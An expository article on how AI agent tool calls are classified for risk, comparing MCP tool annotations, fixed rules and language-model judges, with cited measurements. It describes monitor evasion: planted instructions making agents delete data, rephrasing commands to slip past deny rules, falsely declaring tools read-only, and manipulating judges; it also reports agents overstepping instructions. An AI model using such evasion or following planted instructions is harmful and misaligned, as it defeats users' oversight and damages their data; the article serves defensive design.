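# Precedence between declared metadata, fixed rules and language model judgments in agent safety classification

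## Agent safety classification and the signals it draws on

Agent safety classification assigns a risk class to what an AI agent can do, is about to do or has done. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as shell commands or web services. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The user states a task, the model generates a tool call, a program around the model runs it and returns the result, and the model then generates its next call. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 text from the US standards agency, describes the same arrangement as a general-purpose model embedded in software that lets it do more than write text.

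The model only writes text. To call a tool, it writes a short structured message that names the tool and supplies its inputs, and another program carries out the call. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a weather service offers a tool named get_weather, with a one-sentence description and a location as its required input. The model writes a request with that name and the input "New York", and the service returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. A tool that deletes a database is called in the same way, so the message format does not distinguish it from the weather tool.

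Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to its overview, the two main parties are the host, which is the application the user works in, and the servers, which offer tools to the host. In July 2026 the MCP team reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry of servers. Users can connect a stranger's server as easily as their employer's, and often run several servers in one session.

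Yao and colleagues classify a tool as destructive if a call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An agent may make a destructive call because it misread the task or because somebody planted an instruction in a document it read. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but people who face many approval requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but the result explains why developers want software to help separate safe calls from dangerous ones.

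### Tools, actions and sessions

A monitoring system can classify three different things, at three different times.

A tool gets its class before anyone calls it. The simplest scheme has two classes, read-only and destructive. NIST's table has three, with "constrained write" between reading and unrestricted writing. The host uses the class to set its default behaviour. It may skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. An organisation can also feed the class into a policy engine, a program that applies the organisation's standing rules, such as requiring approval before any destructive tool runs. Tool classes are coarse because they describe the worst call that a tool permits, so a shell that can erase a folder counts as destructive even when it only lists one.

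An action is a single call with its inputs filled in, and it gets its class just before it runs. The usual classes are allow, ask and deny. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the call run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user and a deny rule blocks the call. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a research system with four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or escalate to a human reviewer. Classifying each action separates cases that a single class for the whole tool would group together. For example, a database tool may receive a query that reads a few rows, or one that copies a whole table to an outside address.

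A session is the whole record of a task. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, write it as

τ = (u, c, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)),

where u is the user's request, c the available context, and each pair an action of the agent and the observation that came back. In their study a judge gives the session a risk score from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more makes it unsafe. Their unsafe class covers unsafe or unauthorised behaviour by the agent. A session in which the agent met a planted instruction and ignored it therefore counts as safe. Verdicts on sessions mostly come too late to stop anything. Their use is to screen large numbers of finished sessions and pick out those that deserve an investigation, or to compare ways of running an agent. Anthropic, for example, took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade each for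 severity of harm, to see whether manual approval or automatic review let more harm through.

A session's safety class depends on how its actions combine, as well as on the class of each action. Suppose an agent reads a private mailbox, opens a web page and sends a message. Each step looks ordinary, but if the page contained an instruction to forward the mail, the three steps together are a theft. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol blog concludes from this that the risk profile belongs to the session and not to any single server. Even a read-only tool can be unsafe, because it can fetch a password.

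### The three signals

A signal is any source of evidence about the risk class. Monitoring systems draw on three kinds.

Declared metadata is what a tool's supplier states about the tool. Under MCP, a server can attach optional hints to a tool, including one that marks it as read-only and one that marks it as destructive. The host gets these hints before the first call without extra work. However, they describe the tool in general rather than the specific call, and they come from the party whose tool is under review.

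A fixed rule is a check that code runs without relying on a model's judgment. A rule may block every command that begins with "git push", or approve every edit to a file inside the project folder. Fixed rules include heuristics, such as treating any tool with "delete" in its name as destructive. The same input always produces the same result, which a reader can predict from the rule. A rule produces no result for inputs outside the patterns its author thought of.

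A judge is a language model prompted to classify the safety of a tool, an action or a session. It reads selected material, such as the user's request and the pending call, and returns a class, sometimes with reasons. It can classify a tool nobody has seen before and take into account what the user wanted. It may also abstain, passing the case on without a verdict. The text it reads can sway its judgment.

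### Measuring errors

Every signal makes two kinds of mistake, and the usual measures count them in different ways. Suppose a hypothetical classifier examines 1,000 actions, 50 of which are actually dangerous.

| | Flagged as dangerous | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 38 | 912 | 950 |

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 38 of 950, or 4%.
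- The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it passes: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of dangerous cases that it catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 40 of 78, or about 51%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R in their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 0.625 (papers often write it as 62.5).

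Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95.2% in this table. A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 95%, so accuracy is not very informative when danger is rare.

A related weakness of precision is that it changes with the share of actions that are dangerous, even when the classifier stays the same. If only 5 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same error rates would give 4 correct flags and about 40 false ones, and precision would fall to 9%. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks therefore does not predict precision in ordinary use.

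Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that runs a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls and a false negative rate of 6.6% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the review lowered false positives to 0.4% but raised false negatives to 17%. F1 can hide this tradeoff. In Wang and Gao's comparison, the two best judges had similar average F1 scores, 77.8 and 74.1, but the leader had a precision of 77.1% and a recall of 79.2%, while the runner-up had 91.9% and 64.1%. Someone who wants to miss as few attacks as possible would choose the leader, while someone who has to read every alert would choose the runner-up.

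Because judges can abstain or return failed responses, evaluations also need to report coverage, the share of cases that receive a valid verdict. One judge in the same study was correct in 98.7% of its valid verdicts, but it gave valid verdicts on only 151 of 500 sessions.

### Gaps and conflicts

Any signal may fail to classify a given case. A gap is a case that no declaration or fixed rule classifies. A conflict is a case to which two signals assign incompatible classes, meaning classes that cannot both be true of the same case. For example, "read-only" and "destructive" are incompatible, but a case can be labeled both "destructive" and "contacts outside services" without conflict.

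A missing declaration does not count as a declaration that the tool is harmless, and it cannot conflict with anything. Under MCP, hosts should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive, and many products ask the user whenever nothing else applies. These defaults determine what happens when evidence is lacking, but they add no evidence about the tool, so the case is still a gap. A case cannot be both a gap and a conflict, because in a gap only the judge can give an answer, and there is no other answer to conflict with it.

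A designer can let a language model judge decide only the cases that the declared metadata and fixed rules leave open, or also let it overrule answers that another signal has already given. Both arrangements are described as "a model reviews the agent's actions", but they expose a system to the judge's mistakes to very different degrees. If 10% of cases are left open and the judge errs in 5% of those, a judge that only fills gaps introduces errors in 0.5% of all cases. A judge that may overrule can also introduce errors in the other 90%.

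There is a case for letting a language model judge overrule declarations and rules, since they can be wrong and the judge might correct them. Whether this helps on balance depends on how often the judge is right *when the signals disagree*, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. For example, in 900 cases with two possible classes, a rule that is 99% accurate makes 9 errors and a judge that is 95% accurate makes 45. If the errors never fall on the same case, the two conflict in 54 cases, and the judge is wrong in 45 of them, or five out of six. If the rule were less accurate than the judge, the judge would be right in most of the conflicts.

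If a language model judge only decides cases that no other signal covers, an attacker who manipulates it into a wrong verdict can affect only those cases. If the judge may overrule other signals in both directions, the attacker can also get actions approved that a rule had blocked. Limiting the judge to gaps does not fully protect against manipulation, because an attacker may be able to create a gap by phrasing a command so that no rule matches it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule against commands beginning with "git push" does not match "git -C . push".

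A one-way override lets a signal raise a risk class set by another signal, but never lower it. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a judge replaces most permission prompts, combines this with gap-filling. In Anthropic's published decision order, the user's allow, ask and deny rules come first, then automatic approval of read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and "everything else goes to the classifier", which is the judge. A few sensitive operations, such as writing to certain protected files, go to the judge even when an allow rule matches. The judge can then block a call that the rule would have allowed, but it cannot allow a call that a deny rule blocks. If the judge returns no verdict, the program blocks the action.

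Designers choose how many actions the fixed rules leave to the judge. A user's rule that allows every Python command would keep the judge from examining a large and dangerous class of actions, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules while automatic mode is on. Sending the judge too many actions also does harm. In an earlier version of Yang's system, running the judge on every action lowered accuracy to 88.0% and raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%.

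### Three example cases

The cases below are invented, and they differ in which signals give an answer.

In case A, an agent connects to a new server that offers a tool named sync_view. The supplier has declared nothing about the tool, and no fixed rule matches its name or inputs. The language model judge classifies it as read-only based on its description. This leaves a gap because no other signal contradicts the judge if it is wrong.

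In case B, the supplier of a database tool named run_report declares it read-only. The agent calls it with a query, and a fixed rule that scans queries finds a delete operation. The declaration and the rule therefore conflict before a language model judges the call. The declaration may be false, or it may be accurate because the database account behind the tool lacks permission to delete and the query would fail.

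In case C, the supplier of a tool named archive_records declares it destructive, and no rule matches. The judge infers from the tool's description that it only moves records to a folder from which the user can restore them, and classifies it as harmless. The judge's answer is more permissive than the declaration. The declaration may be overcautious, or the description may leave out what happens to the records after thirty days.

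| Case | Declaration | Fixed rule | Judge | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | no match | read-only | gap |
| B | read-only | finds a delete operation | not consulted | conflict |
| C | destructive | no match | harmless | conflict |

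## What a tool declares about itself

Whether a declaration should take precedence in a conflict like those in cases B and C depends on how often such declarations are true and what happens when they are false. Suppliers make these declarations through four optional yes-or-no fields, called annotations, which MCP's maintainers added to the standard in March 2025.

### The four fields and their defaults

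| Field | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes (false: it only adds things) | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

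The destructive and idempotent fields are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of its developer kits, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system. A weather tool that saves each user's queries would not qualify.

By default, a host should treat a tool without annotations as capable of destructive changes. Model Context Protocol's maintainers made the fields optional to keep servers easy to write, and they acknowledge that hosts vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. A supplier who wants a host to skip the confirmation dialog has to declare that the tool is read-only or that it is not destructive. Setting destructiveHint to true only repeats what the host should already assume.

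Software that fills in the default as soon as it reads the tool list can no longer tell such a declaration from a gap.

The Model Context Protocol specification says hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's draft schema adds that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a host could use a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every field a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. The protocol's maintainers write that, in practice, most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a stranger's server therefore vouches for its annotations, probably without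 knowing they exist.

### How often tools declare anything

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) report the largest count in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tool. About half of the servers responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these, 74.0% set at least one of the four fields.

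That figure is high in large part because one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four fields on every one. Without this publisher, the share of tools with any annotation falls to 52.8%.

Excluding the publisher makes almost no difference to the share of tools declared potentially destructive. Suppliers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they also declare read-only, where the field has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveHint that applies. Suppliers declare that 3.1% of all tools may be destructive (3.2% without the publisher) and that 9.8% only add things. When suppliers classify a tool that can write, they therefore call it non-destructive about three times as often as destructive. Many of these classifications may be right, but they can't be checked from the census, which recorded only what the servers declared.

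In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly drew 400 packages of servers that users install on their own machines, started each one once without repairs or credentials, and got a response from 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. The share was 41.5% in an earlier set of 24 well-known servers that he picked by hand, so samples of familiar servers can make annotation look more common than it is. The random sample covers only one packaging format, which accounts for 30.7% of the registry, and leaves out servers that need credentials to start.

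In Afsar's sample, 72 of the servers that offered tools had annotations on every tool, and 122 had none. Developers appear to annotate all of a server's tools or none of them, so a missing annotation probably reflects the developer's habits more than the tool itself.

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), Shi, Fu and colleagues found even fewer annotations in 100 server projects they selected from GitHub by popularity.

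| Sample | Tools | Tools with at least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random sample of locally installed servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 17.5% |

No single declaration rate applies to MCP tools in general, but in every sample except the full census, roughly half or more of the tools declare nothing. A classifier that relied on declarations would have none to use for those tools.

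### How often descriptions match the code

Nobody has published a large-scale check of annotations against the code behind them. The nearest substitute concerns descriptions, the free text in which a supplier explains what a tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They count a tool as inconsistent if

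(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim),

where Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on the environment, each as claimed and as actually implemented. The second condition runs in one direction only. An effect that the code has and the description omits makes the tool inconsistent, while an effect that the description mentions and the code never produces does not.

Their program, DCIChecker, first collects the tool's description and its code, including helper functions up to three calls deep and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent and, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent. The researchers ask both ways because the wording of the question affects the model's answer. If the two answers differ, the model is prompted again to weigh the reasons given for each. On 400 real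 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent. The full procedure had a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 97.5%.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no usable description, and among the 17,030 that did, the rate was 11.20%. The true rate may be somewhat higher. Of the 400 hand-labelled tools, 200 were ones DCIChecker had passed, and 5 of those were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, DCIChecker missed about 380, and the rate among tools with descriptions is nearer 13%.

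Only some of these mismatches affect a tool's risk class. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that includes a function the code lacks. This usually leads to a failed task, but it is dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. One tool for a currency exchange was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.5% of all the tools. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to echo a message but added a secret key to its reply.

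The 9.93% figure is for descriptions, and the error rate for annotations may be higher or lower. An annotation makes only one claim, while a description makes many, so annotations might be right more often. But few people read annotations, so errors in them may survive longer. Errors in annotations are probably distributed as unevenly as errors in descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. Mismatches on the same server also tended to be of the same kind, and the researchers suggest shared habits and code templates as one possible reason. One false declaration is therefore a reason to doubt the others on the same server.

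### Which hosts act on a declaration

A declaration protects users only if some program acts on it. Yao and colleagues measured how often that happens for destructive tools. They took the 200 most popular eligible code repositories and 800 random ones from the registry. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on signs such as the verbs in their names. Two language models then read the code behind a sample of 366 flagged tools and classed 269 as destructive, with a third model settling disagreements. The models also recorded what each server does before it carries out a destructive call. Two human annotators checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about what the server does for 58.

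The flagging program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to correct for the omissions. Their corrected estimates for all destructive tools follow.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Share |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive annotation | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive annotation | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
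| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a human has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%) leave confirmation entirely to the host. This figure is the sum of the top two rows. The split between them is less certain, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88% for the first row.

Yao and colleagues traced how 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 applications and 16 kits for building agents, handle an ordinary MCP call by default. Thirty-two of them, including all 16 kits, do not ask the user. Seven prompt before ordinary calls, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a judge. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI decides from annotations. It prompts unless the supplier has declared the tool either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and limited to a closed domain. In the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code,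 a destructive hint changes nothing, because they either prompt anyway or never do. However, VS Code, one of the seven that prompt, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only.

In a live test, a destructive annotation stopped no planted deletions when no host acted on it. The researchers built a notes server whose delete tool carried only that annotation, and planted an instruction in its listing tool's output to delete an extra note. Across four agent kits, five inexpensive models attempted the planted deletion in 180 of 400 runs, and all 180 attempts succeeded.

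Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, weighted the tools to represent the registry, and worked out whether a human would have to approve the call. In the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs run without any enforced approval. The researchers calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every host prompted before every tool except those declared read-only or non-destructive. Under that rule, a host would prompt for sync_view in case A, because the tool's supplier declared nothing.

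This rule works because it treats a missing declaration as a warning. A host that prompted only for tools *declared* destructive would miss most destructive tools, since 70% of them have neither that declaration nor a confirmation step of their own.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that the server does not confirm and whose suppliers declared them safe. This is the closest thing to a measured rate of false safety declarations, but it covers only tools that the flagging program caught. Adding the ones it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Some of the declarations may also be honest, because the study counts sending a message as destructive, while under MCP's definitions a supplier could reasonably call it an addition and set destructiveHint to false. A host could partly address this problem by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but users would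 see more prompts.

Even without that change, the applications would ask the user about 82.6% of the tools that the program had flagged but the models judged harmless, up from 32.5%. These harmless tools look dangerous, so the figure does not extend to every tool that only reads data. However, suppliers leave many of those read-only tools unannotated too. The study counts pairs of tools and hosts, so how many prompts a user sees would depend on which tools the agent calls most. People who already approve nearly every prompt would read the additional ones even less carefully.

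### Why a declaration of danger deserves more belief

One argument for treating destructive and read-only declarations differently is that suppliers have different motives for making them. A supplier who declares a tool destructive can expect warnings, confirmation dialogs and fewer users. In *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that ChatGPT showed a confirmation dialog on the web and on iPhones for a delete tool honestly annotated as destructive, but that the Android app blocked the tool. Suppliers therefore have little reason to declare a harmless tool destructive. A supplier with bad intentions, however, has a strong motive to declare a destructive tool read-only, since that may remove the only confirmation dialog before the agent does damage.

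It also takes less to make a "read-only" declaration false than a "destructive" one. "Read-only" means that no call the tool accepts will ever write, so a single overlooked write makes it false. "Destructive" means only that the tool *may* do damage, which is true if any possible call does. Suppliers who add functions to a tool can therefore easily make an accurate "read-only" declaration false, but they would have to remove every dangerous function to do the same to a "destructive" one.

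Declarations of danger are not necessarily right more often than declarations of safety. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tools are destructive, and that suppliers declare 60% of the harmless tools safe and 2% dangerous, and 10% of the destructive tools safe and 20% dangerous.

| | Declared safe | Declared dangerous | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 harmless tools | 480 | 16 | 304 |
| 200 destructive tools | 20 | 40 | 140 |

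Here 96% of the declarations of safety are correct (480 of 500), compared with 71% of the declarations of danger (40 of 56). Most tools are harmless, so even careless declarations of safety are usually correct.

The case for asymmetry has to rest on what an error costs. Let c be the cost of one unnecessary prompt, L the loss from an unapproved destructive call, and p the probability that the tool is destructive given its declaration. If we assume for simplicity that a prompt always prevents the loss, skipping it is worthwhile only when

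p · L < c.

For a tool declared safe, p is 4% in the example, so skipping the prompt is better only if the loss is less than 25 times as bad as a prompt. That may be true of a draft in a scratch folder, but not of a customer database. For a tool declared dangerous, p is 71%, so prompting is better once the loss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a prompt. A host can therefore act on almost anyone's declaration that a tool is dangerous, but it needs much better evidence to act on a declaration that a tool is safe.

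The 4% is also an average over all suppliers, so it does not apply to an attacker who builds a server to steal data and deliberately declares its tools safe. This is why the specification makes trust in the server a condition for relying on its declarations.

Combined with MCP's defaults, Hosmer's proposal to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers produces the same asymmetry. A host that ignores a declaration of danger falls back on the default, which is also "destructive", so only declarations of safety lose their effect. Ignoring a declaration of danger does matter when another signal would classify the tool as harmless, as the judge does in case C. The designer must then decide whether the declaration should stand, which is the purpose of a one-way override.

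### Careless suppliers, copied templates and over-warning

The argument from motive assumes that suppliers think about what they declare, and many probably do not. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, another post on the same forum, a developer describes a tool that the team had declared read-only even though it creates a session on the company's server, which is a write. Nothing in the post suggests an attempt to deceive. Such mistakes weaken the argument from motive, because a careless supplier can wrongly declare a tool either safe or dangerous. They do not weaken the argument from harm, since a false declaration of safety does the same damage whether the supplier lied or was careless. Careless suppliers also mostly declare nothing, and the defaults already treat undeclared tools as dangerous.

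Templates are a greater problem, because they can fill in a declaration that nobody decided on. ToolUniverse, a software framework from a Harvard laboratory, sets read-only to true and destructive to false by default, the reverse of MCP's defaults. A developer who adds a tool that writes data and leaves these values unchanged declares it safe without having considered whether it is. A host cannot tell this declaration from a deliberate one, and the same is true of annotations that a coding model wrote along with the rest of the server.

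Trofimov and Novikov found one combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, repeatable, open-world) on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% once they removed the largest publisher. That publisher's tools may well all be read-only, but its 44,227 sets of annotations may reflect a single decision, so a classifier should not treat them as independent pieces of evidence. However, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one annotation use more than one combination, so somebody or something did distinguish between their tools.

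A template could also mark every tool destructive. Those declarations would be as uninformative as the others but less harmful, because a host that relied on them would treat the tools as if they had no annotations.

Suppliers who over-warn are the hardest case for the asymmetry, since believing them is not free. A cautious company may label every writing tool destructive to protect itself from complaints. Its users then see warnings for harmless calls, learn to click through them and may approve the one that matters. A hostile supplier could even do this on purpose. The damage is limited for now by how rarely suppliers declare danger. If every one of the 3.1% of tools in the census that declare themselves destructive were in fact harmless, a host that believed them all would add needless warnings for 3.1% of tools. Treating silence as dangerous affects 26% of the tools in the same census,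 so missing declarations are a far larger source of needless prompts than exaggerated ones. (Both figures count tools, and a single popular tool that over-warns could still annoy a lot of people.)

Some over-warning also comes from MCP's limited vocabulary. None of its four fields can show that an action can be undone, so the supplier of archive_records in case C has no standard way to say that users can restore the records. The supplier must choose between "destructive", which may overstate the risk, and "only adds things", which is not quite true.

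If hosts asked users to approve tools declared dangerous but ran undeclared tools without asking, suppliers who declared danger honestly would be worse off than those who declared nothing, and some would stop declaring. MCP's defaults avoid this by treating undeclared tools as dangerous. The survey of hosts shows that very few apply these defaults.

### What vetting by a registry changes

The censuses above sampled a registry in which suppliers describe their own servers. Some companies also run directories that they check. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and whichever of readOnlyHint and destructiveHint applies. According to Anthropic's FAQ, missing annotations are the top reason for delay or rejection and account for 30% of rejections. OpenAI requires the annotations in its plugin directory to be correct, and lists wrong or missing ones as a common cause of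 rejection.

Requiring annotations prevents most of the needless prompts that the cautious rule would cause when annotations are missing. Software can automatically check that an annotation is present, but checking that it is true is much harder, and developers who just want to pass may fill in the field carelessly. OpenAI therefore also asks suppliers to justify in writing why each value matches the tool's behaviour. The justification cannot replace the annotation. If a supplier explains that a tool is "functionally read-only" but the tool is not annotated as read-only on its server, the supplier has to correct the server. The developer whose session tool had been declared read-only discovered the problem through such a review.

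Vetting makes a declaration of safety more credible because somebody other than the supplier has checked it, and because the supplier can now lose its listing for a false one. In the invented example, suppose reviewers catch half of the 20 destructive tools that suppliers declared safe. Then 10 of the remaining 490 declarations of safety are false, or about 2%. Skipping the prompt is now worthwhile for losses up to 49 times the burden of a prompt, instead of 25 times. Vetting therefore helps, but not enough to justify letting an agent act on a production database without asking. Anthropic itself warns that "Verification isn't a security audit."

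Reviewers could do better with a program like DCIChecker, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries demand evidence of consistency before they publish a tool. But such a program needs the source code, and Afsar found that in August 2026 half of the servers in the official registry ran only on their suppliers' own machines. Those suppliers need not show anyone their code, and they can change it at any time after a review. MCP can notify a host when the list of tools changes, and a host can compare a tool's annotations with those it saw before, but neither method reveals a change in the code if the declaration stays the same.

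When a mistake would do serious harm, it is safer to enforce a tool's declaration than to trust it. If the operator of run_report in case B gives the tool a database account that cannot delete anything, the tool cannot delete data in that database even if the supplier wrongly declared it "read-only". The Model Context Protocol's maintainers likewise advise using annotations to inform users and relying for guarantees on controls such as network restrictions and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

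## Fixed rules and the questions they can settle

When a supplier has declared nothing, or there is no reason to trust the declaration, a fixed rule requires the fewest resources of the remaining sources of evidence. Rules differ in how much of a tool call they examine. The weakest check only the tool's name, and the strongest identify which file or account the call would affect.

### Four kinds of rule

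A rule that matches names can classify a tool before anyone calls it. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can approve all of a GitHub server's tools whose names begin with "get_". Such a rule typically errs when a name doesn't describe what the tool does. A tool called get_report might also mark the report as read, and a list of alarming verbs would miss sync_view in case A even if the tool overwrote files. Yao and colleagues' flagging program missed about 83% of destructive tools. Suppliers also choose the names, so a name is hardly better evidence than a declaration.

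A rule can instead compare the text of a command with a pattern. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a rule can allow any command that begins with "git status". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that a Codex rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and that Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file. Patterns typically err when commands have similar text but different effects. In case B, a search for the word "delete" would also flag a query that only reads a column named deleted_at. Patterns can also be too narrow. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let a download program fetch pages from GitHub, which fails to match if the address begins with "https" instead of "http". The user then gets a needless prompt.

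A parser does better because it breaks a command into programs, their inputs and the operators that join them. Claude Code uses one to split compound commands. It runs such a command without asking only if every part is allowed, and blocks it if any part matches a deny rule. OpenCode, another coding agent, uses a parser to limit approvals. A user who permanently approves one "git commit" command also approves later ones, but no other git commands. Rules based on parsing typically fail by missing the effects of the programs a command runs. For example, "python cleanup.py" is easy to parse, but the result doesn't show which files the script deletes.

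The strongest rules check the object that a call would touch. OpenCode works out the full path of each file named in a file-changing command, and checks with the user when any is outside the project folder. The typical error is to check the path as written. The UT Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* show a path inside the permitted folder that is a link to a payroll folder elsewhere, so the rule has to follow the link before it compares paths. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

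The same idea works for accounts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested rules for a banking agent, including one that lets it pay only accounts that the user named or that already appear in the transaction history. Without the rules, instructions planted in the agent's material succeeded in 46.5% of attacked runs. With them, no payment reached the attacker's account in 288 runs. However, the rule can also block legitimate payments to new payees. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill, the rule blocked the payment. The rule also allows wrong payments to known payees, and the agent made one in 8 of the 288 runs.

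### Where no rule matches

People usually write a rule for a case they already have in mind, so most of what it matches is what they meant. Users also complain about false alarms, but not about dangerous calls that no rule matched, at least until one does damage. Rules therefore tend to become precise over time without becoming complete. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 22 patterns that flagged none of 329 harmless shell commands but caught only 17% of 220 dangerous ones.

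A set of rules can score highly because its author knew the test well. Yang's 170 rules gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 independently written scenarios, but Yang had patched the rules before this test and does not present the score as a result on unseen cases. In ordinary use, rules often have to handle new commands.

An attacker can also phrase a command so that no rule matches it, and Anthropic writes that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary". The UT Austin slides describe deny patterns as guardrails against accidents. Such guardrails are still useful because many dangerous calls are accidents, but an evaluation on accidental commands will overstate how well the rules resist an attacker.

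A command that the parser cannot read needs separate treatment from one that matches no rule. Recording it as "no match" does little harm if the user has to approve unmatched commands. But OpenCode by default allows anything inside the project folder that no rule covers, and under such a default an unreadable command would run because the program could not examine it. Deny rules would not stop it, since they only work on commands that the program can compare with them.

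Several systems therefore set a cautious default for failures. Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Liu and colleagues' system denies a command that fails to parse if it also contains high-risk terms. OpenHands, a coding agent that takes the worst result from several analyzers, treats a broken analyzer as a high-risk finding. In Yang's system, an internal error sends the action to a human reviewer. Each of these defaults causes some needless interruptions, mostly for long or unusual commands.

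### Checkable questions and judgment questions

Better parsing and longer lists can reduce the number of unmatched cases, but fixed procedures cannot answer some questions. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A rule can check whether the firm disclosed a conflict on time by comparing two dates. It cannot determine whether the conflict was material by comparing recorded facts, because that depends on how much the conflict could matter and to whom.

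A question is checkable, or "decidable" in Rhodes's term, if a fixed procedure applied to stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation. Otherwise it needs judgment. The distinction does not depend on difficulty, since a checkable question may take hours of counting and the answer to a judgment question may be obvious to any reader.

Lawyers have long made a similar distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts, while courts supply much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when they judge what somebody did. Rhodes cites Louis Kaplow's 1992 economic analysis, which compares the costs of the two. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to decide the answers in advance, while standards take more work to apply because somebody has to decide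 each time. Rules are therefore most attractive for situations that recur often, and an agent that makes thousands of similar calls a day is an extreme case.

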